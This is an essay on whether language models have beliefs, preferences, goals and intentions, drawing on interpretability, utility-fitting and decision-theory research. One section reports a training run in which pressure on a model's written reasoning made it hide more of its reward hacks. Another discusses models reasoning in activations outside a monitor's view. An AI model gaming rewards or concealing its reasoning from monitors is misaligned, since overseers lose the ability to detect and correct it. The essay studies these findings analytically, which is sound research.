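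All these tests rely on what a model writes. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's activations how strongly it supports a statement. The probes' probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but modest adjustments were usually enough to make them so. The paper treats these probabilities as estimates of support and doesn't assume that the model has a single true credence.

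A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. To rule that out, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes an experiment in which a model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Its activations represented Texas before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. This shows that the model used the representation, although the experiment concerned a plain belief rather than a degree of belief.

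### Choices and utility functions

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether the choices fitted a single utility function. A model's choices vary from one attempt to the next, so their method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

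where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average utility is 1 higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose A 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models made more coherent choices. This is informative because most patterns of choice don't fit any ranking. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and if a model answered each pair at random, its answers would have about a one in ten million chance of fitting some ranking. They also tested whether models value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as expected utility theory requires. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still fail this test. For example, it might always prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but value a ticket with a 90% chance of Cardiff below one with a 50% chance.

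The consistency of a model's choices could come from imitation, depending on whom the model imitates. Suppose that a third of writers rank three outcomes A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. A model that imitated a random writer each time would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, and no utility function fits those choices. Coherent choices are therefore evidence that a model isn't imitating a crowd, but it could still be imitating one consistent character, which developers deliberately train their models to do. A better test would be whether the fitted utilities predict what the model does in a task where it is never asked for its preferences.

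A model's choices can also depend on the order of the options, so researchers can ask about each pair in both orders and average the answers. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, the average is 50%, and the fitted utility function treats the two outcomes as equally good. The function can therefore fit the averaged choices well even if some of its ties come entirely from the format. Researchers could identify these ties by slightly improving one option and asking again, because an indifferent agent would then choose the improved option, while this model would still pick whichever came first.

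Rewording is harder to correct for because a question can be reworded in so many ways. Potash found that changing "What is the probability that" to "How likely is it that" or "Estimate the probability that" made the gap between Claude Opus 5.5's direct and indirect estimates vary by about 0.34 log-odds, or 8 percentage points near 50%. Those questions had correct answers, whereas a choice between two outcomes has none and so may well be more sensitive to wording. Potash's method could be applied to preferences by asking for each one in several wordings and keeping only the differences in utility that persist. A utility function fitted to one wording describes how the model chooses in that wording, and there is little reason to trust it for others.

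### Goal-directedness and drift

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues count a model's failure at a task as a lack of goal-directedness only if the model has the abilities the task requires and doesn't use them. They measure those abilities separately, estimate how well the model should be able to do on a task that combines them, and compare that estimate with its actual performance.

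Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks whose heights it must first measure. Random choices would produce a tower of height 40, and the model's separate scores for measuring and stacking suggest that it could reach 100. If it reaches 85, it has achieved (85 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 75%, of its potential improvement over random choice. This ratio has the same form as Cano Córdoba's intention quotient, but its upper limit is what this agent could do rather than the best that any policy in the comparison class could do.

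Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The weak point is how they estimate the best score a model could reach with its separate skills. Combining skills is itself a skill, so a model that measures and stacks blocks well may still lose track when it has to do both. Its low score would then reflect a missing ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

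*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests the imitation explanation more directly by changing an agent's environment. The agent coped with changes that made the task look different but left it equally difficult. An agent that was only repeating familiar patterns should have done worse. But irrelevant cues that resembled goals also affected its behaviour, as one would expect if it partly responds to what a goal usually looks like.

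A goal should also last. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones, sometimes over more than 100,000 tokens of text. All the agents tended to drift from the original goal when a task required them to adapt over a long period and the environment pushed them towards something else.

Newer agents are better at keeping to their goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put recent models in charge of a fictional hedge fund and told them to maximise its profits, and they kept to this goal under pressure. But when the researchers started them with a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted from the goal, the stronger agents often carried on drifting.

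An agent with a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense would have gone back to maximising profits, since the goal was neither achieved nor impossible. The result is easier to explain if the agent works out what it is doing partly from the record of what it has done. That also casts some doubt on the good results in the first condition, because an agent that starts well builds up a record of sticking to its goal. (In fairness to the agents, a person who took over a colleague's accounts might also assume that the colleague had reasons for the change.)

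Agents can also neglect a goal after accepting someone's suggestion about how to reach it. According to EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers added plausible but wrong advice to the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, and the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. Following a user's advice is reasonable when users are usually right, so trying the suggested method first doesn't show that the agent lacked the goal. The agent failed by sticking with the method after it stopped serving the goal. An agent that intended the goal and treated the method as a means to it should have abandoned the method at that point.

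### Plans in the activations

To write a rhyming couplet, a model has to end the second line with a word that both rhymes and makes sense. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects possible rhyming words before it starts the second line, then writes the line to end with one of them. It doesn't just write word by word and look for a rhyme at the end.

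In the company's example, the first line is about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model's second line compares his hunger to a starving rabbit's. At the line break before the second line, the model's activations already represented possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers removed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but didn't rhyme.

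When "green" was inserted, the model chose words that led up to it, although nothing in the first line called for "green". Choosing earlier words because they suit a later one is a small piece of means-end reasoning. This result counts more strongly than the timing against the simpler account that "rabbit" becomes likely only near the end, once "carrot", "hunger" and "starving" are on the page.

It's less clear that the represented word is an intention in Bratman's sense. The model represented "rabbit" and "habit" at once, although the line could end in only one. An agent may consider incompatible options together but shouldn't intend both, so at the line break the words look more like options than intentions. By the end of the line the model has settled on one, but the experiments don't show when, or whether it resists reconsidering. One could test for resistance by changing the line halfway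 through so that "habit" fitted better, and seeing whether the model still worked towards "rabbit".

The plan also lasts for only one line. An agent that works on a task for hours needs something that lasts much longer. In many systems this is the written record, which the drift experiments showed to be very influential.

### Written and unwritten reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer seem to deliberate. If this chain of thought is deliberation, it should determine the model's answer or action.

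One way to check whether a model relies on its written reasoning is to insert faults into it. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted five kinds of fault into reasoning about mathematical problems and had 13 models continue from there. Arithmetic errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50–60%, so those models were relying on the text. Skipped steps reduced their accuracy by about 10%, and superfluous steps by at most 6%. Arithmetic errors had much less effect on the accuracy of larger models. The accuracy scores don't show whether these models noticed the mistake and corrected it, as a careful deliberator would, or worked out the answer without much help from the text.

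Written reasoning helps predict what a model will do. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a monitor that reads the reasoning detects misbehaviour better than one that sees only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually more revealing. But text can predict an action without causing it. As in the story of the smoking gene, both might have a common cause, in this case a choice already present in the activations.

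Google analysed reward hacks in an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

| Measure | Change during training |
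|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, hacking-related words stayed at about the same level. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. The model might only have found other words for the same thing, but that explanation fits the rise in unmentioned hacks less well. By the end, the model took more than a third of its shortcuts without writing that it was doing so, so it didn't need to write about a shortcut to choose one. This doesn't show that the written reasoning had no effect on its choices at the start, when the model mentioned nearly nine hacks in ten. Training may have moved part of the selection from the text into the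 activations.

Language models can do some reasoning in their activations, without writing it out. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models get better at this as their perplexity falls, that is, as they get better at predicting text. Some changes of architecture also improve this ability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and this ability are strongly correlated. The Dallas question is a small example of such reasoning, since the model has to find the state before it can find the capital. As models improve, they will be able to solve a growing share of their problems this way, and the written text will then be a less complete record of how they reached a decision.

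In March 2026 OpenAI reported that several leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning when told to. This is some evidence against the view that models write their reasoning for an audience, because a model that did so could change it on request. Control was somewhat greater in larger models and lower in models that had more training after the initial text-prediction stage. The November study, however, found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase control.

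Training can also strengthen the connection between reasoning and output. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their own output. Three models whose reasoning had become hard to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, became easier to monitor again. A model that settled on its output first and then accurately reported it would also score very well, so rewarding informativeness does not quite target deliberation. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, however, the training also made the text matter more for the final answer, which is more relevant to whether the text is deliberation.

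## Whether the model explains reasoning or only describes choice

A language model's choices may fit a utility function closely even if no part of the model stores or compares utilities. The same is true of people's choices, and philosophers debated the human case long before language models existed. Much of that debate concerns theorems that derive utilities, and often credences, from an agent's preferences.

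### What representation theorems prove

A representation theorem starts from axioms about preferences, such as transitivity. It proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, some set of numbers ranks the agent's options by expected utility in exactly the order in which the agent prefers them. Three theorems dominate the discussion:

| Theorem | What the agent ranks | What its preferences determine |
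|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) | Lotteries with known probabilities | Utilities, up to the choice of zero and unit |
| Savage (1954) | Acts with uncertain results | One probability function, and utilities up to zero and unit |
| Jeffrey and Bolker (1960s) | Propositions | A family of paired probability and utility functions |

Leonard Savage treated an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes. In his example, a cook considers adding a sixth egg to an omelette. If the egg is good, she gets a six-egg omelette, and if it is rotten, she has to throw the omelette away. Nobody tells her how likely the egg is to be rotten, so Savage uses his theorem to derive her credence from her preferences.

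In 1926 Frank Ramsey found a way to measure a person's credences from her preferences, which Lara Buchak describes in her handbook chapter *Decision Theory*. Suppose someone wants a prize and doesn't care how a coin lands. If she is indifferent between getting the prize on heads and getting it on tails, her credence in each is 0.5. An observer can measure her other credences by comparing them with a raffle. If she is indifferent between winning the prize if there is a storm and winning it if one of her 20 tickets is drawn in a 100-ticket raffle, her credence in a storm is 0.20.

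Ethan Bolker's theorem for Jeffrey's theory relies on an averaging condition, which Bolker (1998) states in notes for a talk on *The Logic of Decision*. If two propositions A and B can't both be true and the agent prefers A to B, "A or B" must fall between them in her ranking. For example, if she prefers a holiday to a pen, news that she has won one or the other should be worse than news of the holiday and better than news of the pen.

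The theorems let a critic judge an agent's preferences without knowing its utilities. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. Buchak points out that this is weaker than maximising the expectation of the utilities the agent actually has, if it has any apart from its preferences.

### Preferences and states of mind

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compare the theorems to the observation that one can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller. The representation may be accurate about every transaction even though there is no teller inside. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences somehow stay the same, so he still acts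 to keep Irene Adler safe, although he now places a high value on putting her in danger. The theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities, which no longer describe his mind.

The theorem doesn't show that such a state is psychologically impossible. Anyone who objects that it is would be making a further claim about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected.

Lyle Zynda made a related point in 2000. He described an agent that doesn't have probabilities as its degrees of belief and doesn't maximise expected utility, but has the same preferences as an agent that does. In a simple version, the agent's confidence in each proposition is the square of the traveller's credence. It is confident to degree 0.69 that her flight will leave and 0.03 that it won't, and these don't sum to 1. But if the agent weights each outcome by the square root of its confidence in that outcome,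 it makes all the same choices as she does.

Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, accept that such alternatives exist but think inference to the best explanation favours the standard one. Their argument is reasonable for the squares, since squaring a number and then taking its root adds a step that explains nothing about the choices. It is weaker when there is evidence besides the choices. If the agent always reported a confidence of 0.69 when asked, and the number 0.69 appeared in its memory, the more complicated account would be better.

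Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be more than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be less, so no utility function allows both.

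Even if people satisfy the axioms approximately, Meacham and Weisberg argue, rival theories such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory approximate human choices better. One could instead defend the theorem as describing what our credences and utilities would be if our preferences did satisfy the axioms. But people could come to satisfy them in many ways, and nobody has evidence about which one would occur.

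A theorist can also define "credence" and "utility" as whatever the theorem assigns. On this definition, most people have neither, because they violate the axioms. The advice to maximise expected utility also becomes empty, because anyone who has utilities in this sense already follows it.

The evidence against the first two replies comes from humans, so it doesn't apply to artificial agents. Engineers can build a program that satisfies the axioms exactly, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes research finding that language models often violate them, though less when they reason more. The Holmes example does apply to artificial agents, because even perfect coherence doesn't show what produced it.

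Much of economics doesn't depend on whether the model explains a person's reasoning or only describes her choices. The economists Dekel and Lipman hold that the aim of positive theory is prediction and understanding, and a utility function fitted to some of a traveller's choices can predict others. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, an observer can predict that she will prefer a 0.9 chance of Cardiff to Bangkok, and this prediction could fail. But if her utilities only summarise her choices, saying that she chose the 0.9 chance *because* it had more utility adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers therefore treat a preference as a judgement that explains a person's choices, rather than as the choices themselves.

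### Different credences with the same preferences

In Jeffrey's theory, even an agent with perfectly coherent preferences doesn't have a single set of credences that fits them. Suppose a student cares only about passing an exam. Two descriptions of her state of mind are:

| Proposition | Probability, first description | Value, first description | Probability, second description | Value, second description |
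|---|---|---|---|---|
| She passes | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| She fails | 0.50 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| She studies | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| She doesn't study | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.48 | −0.50 |

The four propositions rank in the same order under both descriptions, and studying is the better choice under both. In the first, she is unsure whether she will pass, and failing is as bad as passing is good. In the second, she is fairly confident she will pass, but failing is three times as bad as passing is good. Her credence that she will pass if she studies is 0.80 in the first and 0.92 in the second.

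To get from the first to the second, multiply each probability by 1 + cV, where V is the proposition's value, and divide its value by the same factor:

P′ = P · (1 + cV)

V′ = V / (1 + cV)

Here c is 0.5. The product of probability and value stays the same for every proposition, so a proposition's value is still the probability-weighted average of the values of the different ways it could be true. The ranking stays the same because V′ rises whenever V does, as long as 1 + cV is positive. The probabilities still sum to 1 because the certain proposition, that she passes or fails, has a value of 0. If nothing she can consider has a value above 1 or below −1, c can be any number between −1 and 1, and the probability that she passes can be anything between 0 and 1.

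So her preferences don't even show which of two things she thinks more likely. The first description makes passing and failing equally probable, while the second makes passing three times as probable as failing. The descriptions also differ on whether she will probably study. Steele and Stefánsson note that this limit on what preferences show follows from Bolker's theorem in general.

In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Demski represents each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal coordinate is its probability and whose vertical coordinate is its probability times its value. Rotating all the arrows together preserves the ranking, within limits. In his example, a walker chooses between two paths without knowing which of two worlds she is in, and her choice is no evidence about which one. After a 30-degree rotation, taking the left path is evidence about which world she is in,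 but the recommended path is the same. Demski calls this counterintuitive but correct. Some readers replied that it is only a mathematical trick, and another preferred to justify probabilities first, using only requirements on belief.

That reader's approach seems right for agents whose credences can be examined separately from their preferences. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, mentions two ways to get unique probabilities. One is to assume that utilities have no upper or lower limit, so that 1 + cV stays positive only when c = 0. The other is to treat judgements about which proposition is more probable as basic, alongside preferences. An observer could ask the student whether she expects to pass. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) would likewise start with credences justified by their closeness to the truth,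 then work out what the agent should prefer.

Savage's theorem yields unique probabilities only because it assumes that an outcome is equally valuable in every state. Suppose a traveller has credence 0.2 in a storm, but money would be twice as useful to her in a storm because she would need a hotel. She will value a £10 prize paid only in a storm half as much as a £10 prize paid only if there is no storm, since 0.2 × 2 is half of 0.8 × 1. An observer who assumes that money is equally useful to her either way will conclude that her credence in a storm is 1/3.

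### Utilities as tests of what an agent can do

In *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities* (2026), Rosas describes another way for utilities to arise. His post starts from what an agent can bring about rather than what it prefers. Following Roy Fox, he defines the agent's capability space C as the set of probability distributions over the environment's future that the agent could produce through its choice of policy. He assumes that the agent can also mix policies at random.

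For any utility function u, let h(u) be the highest expected utility the agent could achieve:

h(u) = max over p in C of Σ p(x) · u(x)

Suppose an agent can make an unreliable lamp end up lit with any probability from 0.2 to 0.9. If a lit lamp is worth 1 and a dark one 0, the agent's highest achievable expected utility is 0.9. If the values are reversed, it is 0.8. These two scores are enough to recover the whole capability space, because the first means that the probability of a lit lamp can't exceed 0.9 and the second means that it can't be below 0.2.

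In general, each score rules out some distributions, and all the scores together leave exactly C. Mathematicians call this a duality. The Legendre–Fenchel transform converts between h and the function that is 0 inside C and infinite outside it, so the two contain the same information.

Rosas states explicitly that utilities don't have their usual meaning here. Each utility function is a test that somebody could set the agent, which doesn't want the lamp to be lit or dark. Yet these functions behave much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. Doubling every value and adding 3 doubles the best score and adds 3, without changing which policy is best. The freedom to choose a zero and a unit therefore doesn't show that an agent has desires, since it also exists where there are none.

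The two results concern different exchanges between probability and utility. In the Jeffrey–Bolker case, one preference ranking fits many pairs of credences and values. In Rosas's case, one set of abilities has a score for every utility function, so it doesn't show which one, if any, the agent is trying to maximise.

### Lookup tables and deliberators

The simplest case is a robot that looks up each action in a table but behaves exactly as a deliberating agent would. On a behavioural account of agency, the robot has the same beliefs and goals as the deliberator. On a process account, the two are different because they arrive at their actions in different ways.

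Deliberation is a process that the robot doesn't carry out, which settles part of the dispute. The engineer deliberated when she calculated the entries, and her calculation explains why they suit the goal. The result described earlier, that an optimal policy can always be split into inference and control, shows only that a deliberator could produce the behaviour. A commenter on Grilo's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026) makes the same point, that theorems of this kind aren't instructions to write down probabilities and solve for the best policy.

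It is harder to say whether the robot has beliefs and goals. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, a credence about the tiger's position is a state that changes in response to reports, combines with utilities, and affects every choice to which the tiger's position is relevant. Buchak counts functionalists among those who think utilities are psychologically real, even though functionalists define utility partly by its connection with preference.

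Suppose the prize rises from 10 to 200 in the version of the tiger problem where the game keeps restarting. A deliberator that changes this one number and recalculates will open a door after a single report, because it then expects 0.85 × 200 − 0.15 × 100 = 155 and the extra accuracy from another report isn't worth the delay. The robot will still wait until one side is two reports ahead, unless somebody rewrites the relevant entries in its table. A larger table could include entries for announcements about the prize, so for any finite set of behavioural tests, some table would pass them all. But changing one of the deliberator's utilities affects all its choices together, whereas a table has to be changed one situation at a time. An engineer who can alter a system's parts can look for this difference.

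By this standard, the small graph that counts reports in the tiger problem falls between explaining reasoning and only describing choice. Its current node changes with each report and guides the choice of door, so it functions partly as a credence. But no part of the graph represents the prize, so changing what the agent values requires redesigning the graph.

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and David Lewis, by contrast, hold that finding out what someone believes and wants means finding the attitudes that make best sense of her behaviour. They assume that rational agents act to maximise expected utility given those attitudes. Dennett's intentional stance is a similar view. An interpretationist can say that the robot has beliefs and goals because attributing them makes sense of everything it does.

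The assumption is a problem for interpreting people, who often fail to maximise expected utility but are still intelligible. Buchak suggests interpreting a person's preferences as a whole. If someone usually takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50%, but once leaves it at home when rain is almost certain, we conclude that she finds carrying it a moderate burden and that leaving it was a mistake. This lets us still interpret her, but it also suggests that her attitudes are more than a summary of her choices, since one of those choices can be a mistake.

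A device's size gives some evidence about how it chooses. In the tiger problem, a table covering every sequence of up to 30 reports needs over two billion entries, and one covering up to 300 reports would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A small device that acts well after any such sequence must be using a method that needs less storage, which might be deliberation or might be counting the reports.

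### Whether an intention is a kind of preference or belief

A process account must also specify which states the process involves. Bratman included intentions alongside beliefs and desires, but there are two main ways to do without intentions.

The first account treats intending an act as ranking it above the alternatives by expected utility. A traveller who settles on one of two equally good trains is a counterexample, because she forms an intention while still ranking the trains equally. Bowen adds that a person may prefer the sun to rise without intending anything, and may intend an act while having reason to doubt that she will succeed.

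The second, cognitivism, treats an intention as a belief about what one is going to do, or as a state that includes such a belief. Its defenders include David Velleman and Kieran Setiya. It offers a simple explanation of why intentions should be consistent: an agent who intends to be in two cities at once would have contradictory beliefs.

Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, takes this further than most and holds that even desires are a kind of belief. On his view, a person who asks "What shall I do?" is trying to predict what she will do. She knows from long experience which outcomes people like her pursue for their own sake, so she predicts that she will pursue one of them. In means-end reasoning, she then infers the likely causes of what she has predicted. If she is going to be in Cardiff on Saturday, she will probably have taken a train, so she comes to believe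 that she will take one.

The view has to distinguish intending an act from merely foreseeing it. A guest may know from experience that he will offend his host, but this gives him no reason to do so. Ratoff answers that evidence about a future act counts as a reason only if the agent will perform the act as an end or a means, and will do so because of that evidence. The guest will be rude whether or not he thinks about his past rudeness, so his prediction isn't an intention.

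Ties are a problem here too. The traveller has no more evidence that she will take the 7 a.m. train than the 9 a.m. one. A cognitivist can say that adopting either belief would make it true, but then her evidence supports both equally, and something other than evidence has to select one. Cognitivists also have difficulty with a smoker who has failed to quit ten times. His record is evidence that he will fail again, yet he can apparently still intend to stop. Ratoff sets such cases aside and relies on other philosophers' replies.

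### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents a case that separates reasons for having an intention from reasons for acting on it. A billionaire offers a man $1 million if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable device will detect whether he has the intention at midnight. If he does, he will be paid in the morning, hours before he is due to drink the toxin, and he doesn't have to drink it to keep the money. He may not make a side bet, arrange to become irrational or find a way to avoid the toxin's effects.

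Forming the intention looks easy and very profitable. But the man knows that by tomorrow afternoon he will either have the money or not, and that drinking can only make him ill. He will have no reason to drink, so he expects not to. If he expects this, it is hard to see how he can intend to drink.

If the money has a utility of 1,000 and the illness −1, having the intention has the highest expected utility. The man would adopt it at once if people could adopt intentions for that reason alone. He apparently can't, which is evidence that an intention isn't just another act to choose by its results. Kavka concluded that intentions depend on reasons for the intended act, not on the benefits of intending. Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, observes that the puzzle is therefore about what intending is, as well as when it is rational.

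Both reductions can explain the difficulty. If an intention is a ranking of acts by what they would cause, the man can't intend to drink because drinking ranks below not drinking. If it is a belief based on evidence, he can't intend to drink because his evidence suggests he won't.

A version of the first reduction that uses Jeffrey's formula does less well. At midnight, learning that he will drink would be evidence that he had the intention and will be paid. Suppose his credence that he will be paid is 0.9 if he drinks and 0.1 if he doesn't. Drinking then has a value of 0.9 × 1,000 − 1 = 899, and not drinking a value of 100. In the afternoon he can check his account, and drinking is worse by 1 whatever he finds. Bowen, who holds that intentions aim at expected utility computed by Jeffrey's formula, would have to say which of these values the midnight intention aims at.

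Bratman's theory also faces a challenge, because it justifies stable intentions by their usefulness, which seems to imply that the man should form a firm intention to drink and keep it. Bratman himself did not think that the stability of intentions makes it rational to drink. David Gauthier defended roughly the opposite answer, that carrying out a plan is rational if adopting and following it leaves the agent better off than never having adopted it. The man would end up with 999 instead of 0. One objection is that in the afternoon his real alternatives are 999 and 1,000. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticises Gauthier's answer and a similar one by Edward McClennen.

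The puzzle therefore limits what usefulness can justify, but doesn't refute Bratman. Usefulness can justify a general habit of sticking to plans, but not an intention to do something the agent already expects to have no reason to do. The 7 a.m. train is different because the traveller has a good reason to take it, even though she has an equally good reason to take the other train.

A blindly committed agent, in Rao and Georgeff's sense, would drink the toxin on schedule if an engineer put "drink the toxin" on its stack at midnight. Whether it should be paid depends on whether an intention is only a stored plan that controls later action, as in the BDI software described earlier, or has to respond to the agent's reasons, as in Kavka's argument.

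### Options, framing and the source of utilities

All these accounts assume that somebody has already set up the decision. Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction* (2014) therefore discusses how to frame decision problems before any theory of how to solve them.

Framing includes deciding when two outcomes count as the same. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. These people are inconsistent if the outcome of each trip is "$10 saved for the same drive", but they can be maximising expected utility if the outcomes are "a fifth off the bill" and "less than half a percent off the bill". If theorists may always redescribe outcomes in this way, however, the axioms rule out no behaviour. The theory needs a standard for which differences between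 outcomes may matter to an agent, and the axioms don't provide one.

The list of options also comes from outside the model. A traveller who compares the train with the coach and chooses correctly may have overlooked a cheap night ferry that is better than both. Her choice is still rational under expected utility theory, which ranks only the options she considered. She could assign a value to searching for more options, but she would have to estimate how good the unknown ones are likely to be. In practice, the search depends on memory, imagination or a library of plans.

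The utilities are usually fixed from the start as well. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend the Jeffrey–Bolker theory to agents that refine their values, and prove a counterpart of the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. For example, suppose a traveller can take a beach holiday, which is worth 5, or a walking holiday. She thinks that after reflecting on what she enjoys, she would be equally likely to value the walking holiday at 10 or at 2. If she chooses now, she takes the walking holiday and expects 6. If she reflects first, she can take the beach holiday when she values the walking holiday at only 2, so she expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5.

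The calculation treats the values she would have after reflection as better guides than her present ones. That is plausible for reflection, but she could make the same calculation for a drug with an even chance of making her love walking. To decide whether the drug would be worth taking, she needs a way to tell whether it would refine her values or merely change them.
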